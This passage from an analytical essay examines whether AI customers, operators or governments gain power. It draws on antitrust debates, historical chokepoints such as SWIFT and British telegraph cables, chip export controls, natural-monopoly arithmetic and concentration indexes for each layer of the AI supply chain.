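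Someone also has to pay to train a model that is given away. Nvidia has a good reason to do so, because cheap models increase demand for chips. Giving models away would take profit from companies that sell access to theirs, but some of that profit would go to Nvidia instead of the ministry. Other developers might stop publishing their models once they had attracted enough customers. They couldn't recall the files that people had already downloaded, so customers would still have an alternative, though it would become outdated.

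### Whether customers have time

Narayanan and Kapoor also make one of the best-known arguments that society will have time to adjust. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, "normal" covers technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They distinguish three stages, which are the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, when people change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limits. A developer can release a better model overnight, but a hospital still has to test it, train its staff and satisfy its regulator.

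The main historical example for this case is the electric factory. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity did little for measured productivity. Factory owners got the big gains only after they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers, which the power companies couldn't do for them. If AI follows the same pattern, much of its value will come from changes that customers make themselves, and operators will find it hard to charge for those changes.

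Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that this use amounted to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. People use AI far more now, so these numbers are out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor say the argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because organisations would still be slow to change.

A slow transition would help customers because courts and legislatures would have longer to write rules, and organisations that hadn't yet rebuilt their work around one operator could still refuse a bad offer. But slow adoption also gives operators years to sign up customers, and regulators don't always use the time they have. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of social media, where regulators were slow to act and researchers still disagree about how much harm the companies' algorithms have done.

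*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is fair, because forty years of slow electrification can't show what happens if AI becomes able to do the reorganising as well. Narayanan and Kapoor don't promise that customers will gain. They list concentration of power among the risks of normal AI and recommend more competition and more open models, while conceding that both might make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

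### Low prices and power over customers

The most serious objection to the claim that customers gain is that a company can charge low prices and still be powerful. Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, made this argument in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017). Amazon had lost money for its first seven years, and its best annual profit was still less than 1% of its sales. Customers loved it, and since the 1970s and 1980s American antitrust law had treated low consumer prices as evidence of healthy competition, so Amazon had largely escaped scrutiny.

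Khan thinks this approach misses two dangers. One is predatory pricing, which means selling below cost to drive out rivals. It makes sense for a company whose investors reward growth over profit, though courts had regarded it as irrational and therefore unlikely. The other is that rivals depended on Amazon for services such as delivery and a marketplace, and Amazon could use what it learned about them to compete against them. Amazon's low prices for readers also didn't protect the publisher Hachette, whose books Amazon removed from its site during a dispute in 2014.

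The two dangers need different answers. Suppose operator A charges the 100 offices $6,000 for two years, losing $800,000, and B gives up. If A can then go back to $26,000, it recovers its losses in six months. Baumol points out that this can't work in a perfectly contestable market, because a new rival would appear as soon as A raised its price. Open-weight models also help. If the offices could run an equally good free model for $14,000, A could charge no more than that and would need two years to recover its losses, and B might be back by then.

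Contestability and a free model offer less protection against Khan's other danger, because it can arise without prices ever being high. A legal-software firm could be paying very little for its tokens when its supplier starts selling contract drafting too. The firm could protect itself by switching suppliers, but only if it realised in time what was happening.

Carl Shapiro, twice chief economist of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, is wary of inferring market power from a small number of suppliers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, summarises his argument that a national market share may not describe any market in which customers choose, and that concentration can rise because the best firms win more business. If 80 of the 100 offices chose A because its summaries were better, the market would become more concentrated and the offices would be better off. The reason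 concentration rose therefore matters, and it has to be worked out separately for each market.

*Trends in Competition in the United States* (Shapiro and Yurukoglu, 2024) finds no widespread decline in competition across the economy. Other economists disagree, partly over markups, the gap between a firm's price and its marginal cost. Akimitsu cites an estimate that the average markup rose from 21% in 1980 to 61%. *The Myth of Declining Competition* (ITIF, 2026) quotes a study that excludes finance and insurance and finds a much smaller rise, from just under 30% in the mid-1980s to about 35% in 2016. A critic in The Sling accuses Shapiro and Yurukoglu of dismissing a growing body of research and people's own experience of consolidation. These arguments concern the American economy in general and can't settle whether AI operators have market power.

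Shapiro (2018), in *Antitrust in a time of populism*, supports tighter control of mergers and close scrutiny of the most powerful firms, including those in technology. He and Khan disagree less than they first appear to. The point that a large market share can be innocent counts against arguments that rely only on the number of operators, but Khan's argument rests on what Amazon could do to businesses that depended on it.

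Shapiro's warning is least persuasive where customers have no substitute. Akimitsu finds that the use of frontier models is spread across a dozen providers, while a single company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. He calls such inputs chokepoints, parts of a network that others cannot bypass. Each is a small part of the final cost of AI, so even a steep price rise would hardly raise the ministry's bill. The danger is that the supply stops altogether. Competition authorities can do little about this because most of the chokepoints are under foreign or state control, and governments fight over them with export controls instead.

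## The case that governments gain

In 2019 the Dutch government stopped ASML from shipping its most advanced chip-printing machines to China. ASML had to give up the sale even though no other company makes these machines. People who think governments gain expect that AI operators will also have to obey governments, however much they can demand from their customers, because their offices, staff and data centres are within reach of some state's courts and police.

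### How a network grows a hub

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, give the best-known account of how governments gain power from networks. They argue that networks rarely stay evenly spread, because newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, and network effects strengthen this tendency. Eventually a few hubs handle most of the traffic, and they are hard to leave because many users would have to leave together. Businesses build these hubs to make or save money, and governments usually discover later what they can do with them.

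A state with authority over a hub can read what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people could watch everyone else. The state can also stop an enemy from using the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

To watch others through a hub or deny them service, a state needs jurisdiction, which it has if the hub is on its territory or its law binds the company that runs the hub. It also needs an agency that knows what to ask for and a law that makes the company comply. Denying service hurts a target only if the target also has no good alternative. If several countries have authority over the hubs, their governments may also have to agree.

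The United States had jurisdiction over the biggest internet companies for years but mostly used it for surveillance. Under the PRISM programme, it compelled them to hand over records about foreigners. "This is a home game for us," said Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency. But the government had few laws it could use to make these companies cut people off from their services, and it thought an open internet was good for American business and diplomacy.

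Undersea cables can give a government much wider reach for surveillance than for cutting off access. Porcellacchia, Trebesch and Wache (2026), in *Digital Chokepoints*, estimate that about 70% of global data flows cross at least one cable that an American company owns or part-owns. When they modelled the United States barring each country in turn from those cables, they found the worst losses in Central and South America, which have the fewest alternatives.

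### SWIFT

SWIFT is a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by the bank that became Citibank. By 2016 it linked about 11,000 institutions and carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year.

In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT had a monopoly and was obliged to open its network to more institutions, much as a utility would be. This was fairer to the institutions SWIFT had shut out, but it also brought more of the world's payments into one place. A rule meant to limit SWIFT's power therefore made SWIFT more useful to governments.

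In 1992, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering asked for SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused, saying it was only a carrier, like a telephone company. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas that SWIFT found hard to resist because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. The Treasury then secretly used the data for years to trace terrorist money.

In 2012, a US Senate committee backed sanctions against SWIFT if it continued to serve Iranian banks, and the EU banned it from doing so. SWIFT then disconnected the banks. Iran's foreign minister later made reconnection a priority in the nuclear talks. Iran faced other sanctions too, so nobody can say how much this one contributed to its willingness to negotiate.

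When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the EU opposed cutting Iranian banks off from SWIFT again. SWIFT cut them off anyway under threat of American sanctions, although it said it did so for the stability of the financial system. Farrell and Newman had expected that cutting off a country's banks would require both the United States and the EU to agree, but in this case the American threat was apparently enough.

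### Britain's telegraph cables

Britain had used the same methods a century earlier. According to Headrick's *Radio Versus Cable*, British firms owned 56.2% of the world's undersea telegraph network in 1908, American firms 19.5% and French firms 9.4%. Americans owned the busiest Atlantic cables, but many foreign cables came ashore in Britain or its colonies, where officials could read or stop the messages.

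In 1898 British and French forces confronted each other at Fashoda, on the upper Nile. The British had a telegraph line to London and wouldn't let the French use it. Porcellacchia and colleagues describe how the British commander sent selectively gloomy reports about the French expedition, which helped persuade Paris to back down. During the Boer War, which began the next year, Britain banned telegrams in code or foreign languages south of Aden without London's approval. This disrupted French and German contact with their African colonies, though neither country was at war with Britain.

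Britain also protected itself with the All-Red Line, a ring of cables completed in 1902 that came ashore almost entirely on British territory. Bruton's *British cable telegraphy in World War One* cites a 1911 review which found that an enemy would have to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain, 15 to isolate Canada and 5 to isolate South Africa. In 1912, according to the Maritime Foundation's *The security of subsea cables*, a defence committee approved a plan to cut Germany's main cables if war came.

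Britain declared war on Germany on 4 August 1914. Within hours, a British ship called the Alert had cut Germany's undersea cables, severing almost all of its communications with the outside world, according to the BBC's *How Britain pioneered cable-cutting in World War One*. Britain also posted censors across its empire, including 180 in Britain who handled 50,000 messages a day.

Losing its cables also forced Germany to send messages along lines that Britain could tap. The United States, then neutral, let German diplomats use its diplomatic cable to reach Washington. That cable went through a relay station in England, which British naval intelligence was secretly monitoring (Cox 2016, *Zimmerman Telegram*). In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a telegram proposing an alliance with Mexico against the United States. British codebreakers read it, and its publication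 enraged Americans. The telegram and German submarine attacks on shipping were major reasons the United States entered the war that April.

A German inquiry decided the codes were safe and blamed a traitor, according to the US Department of Defense's *The Zimmermann Telegram*. People usually notice when someone cuts them off but may never learn that someone has been reading their messages.

### How Britain's rivals responded

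Britain's rivals started building their own lines after the shocks of 1898 and 1899. Germany opened a direct cable from Emden to New York in 1900 with heavy state support, France subsidised new cables, and President McKinley wanted a Pacific cable "wholly under the control of the United States". The same pattern appears in data Porcellacchia and colleagues collected for 1850 to 2025. When military threats around the world rose by one standard deviation, countries on good terms with the leading cable power built about 47% more cable, and countries on bad terms about 122% more. This is a correlation, but it fits what ministers said at the time.

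Headrick calls the French and German effort "a hopeless endeavor", because cables were expensive and British ships could still cut them. Germany's new lines were no use to it after the first days of the war.

Radio changed the balance much more. In 1923 France had 3,150 kilowatts of long-distance transmitters and the whole British Empire had 700. Shortwave radio followed a year later and cost a twentieth as much for the same reach. A German author had already called wireless "the path to freedom" in a 1922 work quoted by Evans.

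But anyone could listen to radio, and the Allies regularly read German and Japanese messages in the Second World War. To keep government communications secure, Britain kept its cables, including barely used ones, at a cost of about $2.5 million a year. It merged the country's overseas telegraph and radio companies so that radio profits would pay for the cables, which were, according to Headrick, a heavy burden on the new company.

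Radio finally weakened Britain's hold because it didn't need British cables. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably an open-weight model that runs on modest hardware. A second set of national data centres, filled with the same imported chips, looks more like the Emden cable.

### Where AI computing is, and whose law reaches it

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, ask how much AI computing is on a country's territory, and which countries' companies own the data centres and supply the chips. They studied nine cloud providers that together have about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 225 cloud regions, or clusters of linked data centres. The 132 regions with AI chips were in just 33 countries, and only 24 of those countries had the infrastructure to train models. The count covers public clouds, so it leaves out most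 private and government machines.

States claim authority over what happens on their territory and over their own companies abroad, so a data centre's location doesn't settle whose orders its operator must follow. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of the total value. Among projects with reported AI uses, their share of the value was 56%. Chinese companies' share of the total value was about 5%, probably an underestimate because public information on China is poor.

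The American share may also be too low, because the operator is unknown for 36% of the value. American companies had about three-quarters of the value with a known operator (48 of the remaining 64 percentage points). But investment is only a rough guide to computing capacity, and some of these projects may never open.

A customer that uses several operators can still depend on a single government. Akimitsu measures concentration by squaring each supplier's percentage share of a market and adding the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The cloud market scores 1,410 when counted by company, below the 1,800 at which US agencies call a market highly concentrated. But an American sanctions order binds every American company, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have about 60% of the market. Counting by country therefore gives a score of at least 3,600. A benefits ministry that splits its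 letters among all three is fairly safe from a price rise by one of them, but it has no protection from a US government order that binds them all.

### Laws that compel disclosure or denial

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 settled a dispute over emails that Microsoft kept in Ireland. It requires a provider under American jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored, when it receives a valid legal demand. If an American company processes the ministry's letters in a data centre in the ministry's own country, an American warrant can still reach any copies the company keeps, though a company that deletes each letter straight away has less to hand over.

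PRISM rested on a separate law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which let agencies target foreigners abroad without individual warrants. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist intelligence work. Richardson and colleagues point out that legal claims like these don't guarantee control, which also depends on enforcement, company cooperation and agreements between governments.

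The main American law for denying service is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Once a president declares an emergency over a foreign threat, he can forbid American companies to deal with named foreigners, and no judge has to approve the order first. The Defense Production Act lets a president put defence orders ahead of a company's other customers. If chips were short, this priority could slow the ministry's service even if nobody had decided to punish the ministry.

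### Chip export controls

In October 2022, Washington began requiring a licence to sell AI chips to China if they exceeded two limits. The first limit applied to a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. The second limit applied to the speed of a chip's connection to other chips. Nvidia slowed that connection and sold the result in China as the A800. A year later, Washington dropped the connection test, and the A800 needed a licence too.

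American law applies directly to Nvidia because the company is American. It applies to TSMC in Taiwan through a rule covering foreign goods made with American software or machinery. The US government wanted help from the Dutch and Japanese governments in restricting equipment from ASML and its Japanese counterparts, and both governments announced their own restrictions in 2023.

Chips are suited to government control because few companies can do some of the steps in making them. Akimitsu finds that one firm does nearly 90% of the advanced packaging that joins an AI chip's processor to its memory. Three firms make essentially all of the fast memory.

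China has chokepoints too. It produces almost all of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips. It banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024, then suspended the ban in November 2025 during a trade truce. But gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, which many countries have. Akimitsu concludes that this kind of dominance comes from investment in refining, so other countries can break it by investing too.

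American controls face the same problem. Farrell and Newman think that an earlier ban on supplying the Chinese firm ZTE pushed Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. The more often a state uses a chokepoint, the more reason its targets have to develop alternatives, and the suppliers lose sales in the meantime.

Export controls also do little about chips that have already left the country. A Chinese developer that couldn't import a chip could often rent one in another country. Richardson and colleagues see the operators as a way to close this gap, since they can check who is using the chips and refuse service. If governments take up this idea, operators will become more useful to them than chipmakers, who lose most of their control once they sell a chip.

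### Buying sovereignty

Most governments have no large operator to command, and many are spending heavily to depend less on other countries' operators. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* describes the policies they use, such as data localisation, sovereign clouds and multilingual models. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act, for example, sets four tiers of European ownership and localisation.

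American companies sell much of what these programmes buy. Tech Policy Press' *Sovereignty Myth-Making in the AI Race* quotes Nvidia's chief executive as saying, "Every country needs sovereign AI." Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examines products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI. It finds that they can give a country more control over its computing, its data and the way it runs models, but often leave it dependent in different ways.

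How much a country gains depends on which kind of dependence it removes. If a government ministry moves its letters to a local data centre run by an American company, the country's government can inspect the building, but the US government can still order the company to disclose data or stop work. If a local company runs the same data centre on Nvidia chips, the US government loses its easiest way to obtain the letters. It could still block new chips and software updates, but the installed chips would keep working, probably for years, so the ministry would have time to find another supplier.

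Few countries have got that far. Projects operated by domestic companies made up only 11% of the total project value that Richardson and colleagues recorded, and 19% of the value of AI projects. Even the Swiss institutions that trained Apertus on public computers used Nvidia chips.

A country can make itself safer without replacing everything. If the ministry could run an open-weight model at home for its most urgent letters, a cut-off would cause delays instead of a collapse, and the threat of one would be less effective. Some governments may reasonably decide that even this costs too much. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Behind AI, a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics*, one option for Britain is to keep using the big American clouds and manage the dependence politically.

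### Are the companies becoming powers themselves?

The political scientist Ian Bremmer thinks accounts like this underrate the companies. In *The Technopolar Moment*, a 2021 essay for Foreign Affairs, he argued that the largest technology firms have a kind of sovereignty over digital space, where they set rules that governments struggle to control. He pointed to the days after a crowd stormed the US Capitol in January 2021. Without orders from any court or regulator, Facebook and Twitter suspended President Trump's accounts, and Amazon, Apple and Google stopped serving Parler, a social network popular with his supporters.

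States also depend on these companies. Even GCHQ and MI5, two of Britain's intelligence agencies, reportedly store secrets on Amazon's systems, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. A government that relies on a supplier in this way has to think carefully before punishing it.

Stephen Walt, a scholar of international relations, replied in Foreign Policy that states would remain the dominant powers. Companies have no armies or police, and they need governments to enforce their contracts and protect their property. China had shown its power over companies in November 2020, when regulators halted a share sale by Ant Group worth more than $30 billion, two days before trading was due to start. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised the regulators in public.

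The case of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, partly supports both views, because the company could reject Taiwan's terms but Beijing had ways to put pressure on its owner, Elon Musk. Taiwan has a strong interest in satellites because it relies on undersea cables that an enemy could cut. It insisted that Starlink operate through a joint venture with a local majority owner. SpaceX refused, and as Porcellacchia and colleagues report, Taiwan still had no Starlink service in mid-2026. Musk has acknowledged that Chinese officials told him not to launch Starlink in China, where he has large business interests.

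AI operators are probably easier for governments to command than the social networks Bremmer had in mind. Their data centres take years to build, need huge grid connections and can't leave the country. Bremmer has partly revised his view. His 2025 essay, *The Technopolar Paradox*, describes technological and state power as increasingly fused, which makes it harder to tell whether companies or governments are giving the orders. Open disputes between an operator and its home government would provide the best evidence, because when the two agree, an obedient company is hard to distinguish from a captured government.

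## Whether supply will stay in few hands

Operators and governments would lose much of their leverage if new suppliers of AI kept appearing, but new suppliers are unlikely in any layer that turns out to be a natural monopoly.

### The natural-monopoly arithmetic

Suppose an AI service has fixed costs of $10 billion a year, which the supplier pays however few customers it has, plus $1 for each unit of work. Customers want 10 billion units a year. A single supplier spends $20 billion in total, or $2 a unit. If four equal suppliers split the market, each spends $10 billion on fixed costs and $2.5 billion on its 2.5 billion units, which comes to $5 a unit. With any number of equal suppliers, the average cost of a unit is:

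running cost + (number of suppliers × fixed cost ÷ total demand)

The four suppliers together spend $50 billion on work that one could do for $20 billion. But a single supplier could still charge $4 rather than $2, and cut its price to just above $1 if a rival appeared. Potential rivals would know this and stay away. This is why governments that accept a monopoly in water usually regulate its price as well.

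AI looks like a good candidate for natural monopoly because models are expensive to train but cheap to use. Narechania made this argument about machine learning in 2022. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, also expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) described fierce competition among the leading developers but still thought the market could tend towards concentration later.

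### Where AI departs from the arithmetic

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that whether a market is a natural monopoly depends on how large the fixed cost is compared with demand. They cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, and suggest that answering ChatGPT's users costs about $5 billion. On those figures, one supplier would spend $6 billion. Four suppliers that each trained a model and shared the same users would spend $9 billion, or 50% more. In the textbook example, four suppliers spend 150% more than one.

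But developers' fixed costs also include failed experiments and research that never reaches a product. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on serving users. If four companies split those users and each had to repeat the research, they would spend $22 billion in total, compared with $7 billion for one company. OpenAI has many more users now, so serving them probably takes a larger share of its computing budget. Still, whether AI resembles a natural monopoly depends heavily on how much research a rival has to repeat, and Goldstein and Salib say little about this.

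Goldstein and Salib's better argument is that a rival can wait for training to get cheaper. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. A model that costs $10 billion today would cost $3.5 billion in a year and $1.25 billion in two. In the textbook example, four suppliers who each stayed a year behind the leader would have an average cost of $2.41 a unit, compared with the monopolist's $2. If they stayed two years behind, their average cost would fall to $1.50, which is less than the monopolist's, but their customers would have to accept an older model. Goldstein and Salib compare this to a railway boom in which the cost of laying track halved every eight months, so that a second line would soon cost very little.

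GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, cost over $100 million to train. DeepSeek released a better model, V3, in December 2024 and reported a training cost of just over $5 million. If the cost had followed the trend of halving every eight months, it would still have been about $16 million by then. Critics point out that DeepSeek's figure leaves out its earlier research. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure also leaves out earlier research, and that anyone can now repeat what DeepSeek did.

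A follower also gets a lot for its money because the returns to computing power diminish. Goldstein and Salib say that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power, so a company that spends a tenth as much may be only slightly behind. How much a small gap matters depends on the task. If one model gets 99% of steps right and another 98%, few people would notice the difference in a single answer. But on a 100-step task where any mistake ruins the result, the first would succeed 37% of the time and the second 13%. So as customers hand over longer tasks, the best model could be worth more, even if its lead on each step shrinks.

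Products also differ: one model might write better code and another might handle Polish better. In the textbook example, splitting the market among four suppliers adds $3 to the cost of a unit. That is too much for the benefits ministry if all four models write the same summaries, but a hospital might pay it for a model that is better at medicine.

Finally, the arithmetic depends on suppliers always being able to produce more at the same running cost. The owner of a trained model can copy it onto any number of chips, but data centres have limited capacity, and once they're full a rival may be able to build the next one just as cheaply. If any part of AI is a natural monopoly, it is more likely to be training models than serving them.

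### Does popularity make a model better?

User data could also create a monopoly, because a popular model might collect more of it, improve faster, and become more popular still. Goldstein and Salib think this mattered more before late 2024, when developers still improved models mostly by training them on more human writing. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, where a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Engineers can write those problems without any users. This weakens the argument from user data, but a company with a popular coding assistant can still see which of the assistant's suggestions programmers keep.

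The companies that build products on a model also learn from experience. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a market with an established developer, a later entrant, and a firm that adapts models for its own customers. The more people use the firm's product, the more cheaply it can adapt the established developer's model, which gives it a reason to stay with that developer. If the firm can apply the same experience to the entrant's model, the established developer finds it much harder to keep the firm as a customer. For example, a legal-software firm can use a good set of test contracts to check any model, but what it has learned about the quirks of one model won't help it adapt another.

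### How concentrated each layer is

Akimitsu measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of suppliers' squared percentage shares. Four equal suppliers score 4 × 25², or 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same score.

Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google 28%, 21% and 14% of the world cloud market in the last quarter of 2025. The sum of their squared shares, a measure of concentration, was 1,421. By the third quarter of 2026 their shares were 26%, 19% and 16%, according to Haranas, which lowers the sum to 1,293. The next six companies add only about 50 points.

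| Layer | Largest shares | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model use on OpenRouter, July 2026 | 19% for the leader | About 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud, third quarter of 2026 | 26%, 19%, 16% | About 1,350 | 7.4 |
| Chip-design software | 74% for three firms | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 57% for the leader | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| AI chips | About 86% for one firm | At least 7,396 | 1.4 at most |
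| Advanced packaging | 90% for TSMC | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Most advanced chip-printing machines | 100% for ASML | 10,000 | 1 |

All the figures except those for cloud come from Akimitsu, who gives no index for AI chips because only the leader's share is available. That share alone would contribute 86², or 7,396, to the index. Shares of the chip market can leave out chips that a company designs for its own use, as Google does on a huge scale.

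In 2023, US antitrust agencies lowered their threshold for a highly concentrated market from 2,500 to 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Chip-design software is above the new threshold but below the old one. The agencies use the threshold to screen mergers, and it doesn't make a large market share illegal.

The low score for models is the least trustworthy number in the table. OpenRouter is a service that lets customers send requests to many models, so it attracts people who like to switch. A bank that signs a three-year contract with one operator doesn't appear in its data. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic took 40% of businesses' spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those shares give an index of 2,770, well above the line.

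Menlo's estimates for 2023 were 50% for OpenAI, 12% for Anthropic and 7% for Google, which give an index of 2,693. Paid access was therefore about equally concentrated in both years, but the leader lost almost half its share and a rival that had been much smaller overtook it. A customer in 2023 had good reason to worry about depending on OpenAI, and two years later had a better alternative. The index measures shares on one date, so it can't show whether a leader's position is secure or three companies are competing hard for it.

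Measured concentration also depends on the geographic area counted as the market. Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that AWS and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of British cloud spending. Those two companies alone contribute between 1,800 and 3,200 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for Britain, while the worldwide market looks only moderately concentrated. The British figure is the relevant one for a customer that must keep its data in Britain.

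### Entry into the cloud business

West (2026) told the US Senate Banking Committee that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier. They expected to spend about $700 billion over the year. Few companies can match that, and a newcomer spending even 1% as much would need $7 billion.

Yet some newcomers have found the money to enter the market. CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out AI chips, increased its quarterly cloud revenue from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in two years. It had 2% of the world market in the third quarter of 2026, the same share as Anthropic and slightly less than SpaceX. Customers spent 55% more on cloud services that quarter than a year before, so a new company could grow without taking anyone's existing customers. AWS increased its sales by 39% but still lost three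 percentage points of market share.

The top of the market has changed less than this suggests. Synergy Research Group's *Amazon, Microsoft & Google Grab the Big Numbers* (2021) put the three leaders' market shares at 33%, 20% and 10%, or 63% together. They now have 61% of a market almost four times as large. The index for the three fell from 1,589 to 1,293 because Amazon's share shrank by seven percentage points. The three are now closer in size, but customers still choose among the same three leaders.

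Getting electricity may be harder than getting money. Akimitsu reports that a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, up from less than two in 2008, and that new transmission lines can take four to eight years. Anyone who already has a connected site therefore has an advantage that rivals can't quickly buy and that market share indexes don't measure. A shortage of power also keeps usable chips scarce, since chips can't run without it.

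### Falling prices and the models that follow

Epoch AI found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year on average. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell much faster, dropping 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. Goldstein and Salib note that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3, but $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 in August 2025.

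Falling prices are good for customers but weak evidence of competition. Suppose an operator's cost per job falls from $1 to 10 cents, and it cuts the price from $2 to 50 cents. The customer pays a quarter as much, but the operator now charges five times its cost instead of twice. Even a monopolist would usually cut its price when its technology is improving rapidly, because it can make more money by selling more.

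The speed at which costs fall matters mainly because it affects how long a lead stays profitable. If costs drop 13-fold a year at a steady rate, a customer who waits six months pays about 28% as much for the same result. An operator can charge a high price for a new ability only while customers are unwilling to wait and rivals cannot match it.

Open-weight developers make up much of the group following the leading companies. Goldstein and Salib put them about six months behind, citing an article from November 2024. Epoch AI's own estimates were about a year at that time and about three months in October 2025, though the two estimates used different measures. Any such figure compares released models, so it leaves out whatever the leading companies have built but not released. It also depends on benchmarks, which developers can specifically target.

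Amazon released the newest challenger, an open-weight model called Ergo, on 1 December 2026. The Rundown AI reported that Ergo completed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. If Claude cost $1 a task, 100 tasks would cost $100 with Claude and leave 15 failures to fix, or $10 with Ergo and leave 35. Ergo would be the better buy if fixing a failure cost less than $4.50. A programmer's time costs far more than that, so a company would probably pay for Claude. A company whose software can detect failures automatically and pass only the hard tasks to Claude could save most of the money.

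Ergo adds a supplier to the model layer, but its maker, Amazon, is the largest company in the cloud layer. Amazon can afford to give the model away because many of the people who run it will rent Amazon's computers. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that beat Ergo on two coding tests, is a better example of competition from outside the big American clouds. Akimitsu found that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026 and American models for 33%, leaving almost nothing for other countries. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their models, or Western governments banned them, American operators would face much less pressure to keep their prices down.

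*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts that the market will come to resemble the electricity grid, with several providers, near-commodity prices, and most of the value going to users. The comparison also supports the view that supply will stay concentrated. Many countries have competing power stations, but the wires that carry the power are nearly always a monopoly. Competition among models could likewise leave the chips and data centres they run on in very few hands.

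### The partnerships between clouds and developers

Suppliers in different layers are also tied to one another, which counting them layer by layer misses. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a report on Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The cloud companies had committed more than $20 billion between them. In return they received large financial stakes, a share of the developers' revenue, and various rights of consultation, control or exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the money on their partners' cloud services.

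That last condition means an investor gets part of its investment back as sales. An independent cloud company that wants the developer's business competes with a rival that is, in effect, paying the developer to choose it. The staff were also concerned that other developers might struggle to get chips and engineers, that the partners might find it costly to switch clouds, and that the cloud companies might learn technical and commercial secrets that their own model teams could use. The report described these effects as possibilities and did not find that any company had broken the law.

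Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, goes further and calls the developers "subordinate partners" in coalitions led by the big cloud companies. This now looks too strong, because a developer can bargain when several of those companies want it as a customer. OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with AWS in November 2025, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have become cloud suppliers themselves.

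Looser ties, such as investment stakes, have a different drawback. Amazon, already a major investor in Anthropic, took part in OpenAI's $110 billion funding round in February 2026. It profits when either company does well, so it has less reason than an outsider to want a price war between them. An index that counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon as three separate suppliers does not reflect this shared interest. But a company that works in several layers can also bring competition to one of them. Google began designing AI chips for its own data centres, and they are now the most serious alternative to Nvidia's.

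### Which layer earns the profit

The cloud companies earn good profits, though less per dollar of sales than Nvidia, whose profit margin is 56%. In the third quarter of 2025, AWS had an operating income of $11.4 billion on sales of $33 billion, or about 35%, and Google Cloud's margin was about 24%. Microsoft doesn't publish a profit for Azure alone. These figures cover ordinary cloud services as well as AI. They are also before tax, while Nvidia's margin is after tax, so the comparison makes the cloud companies look slightly more profitable relative to Nvidia than they are.

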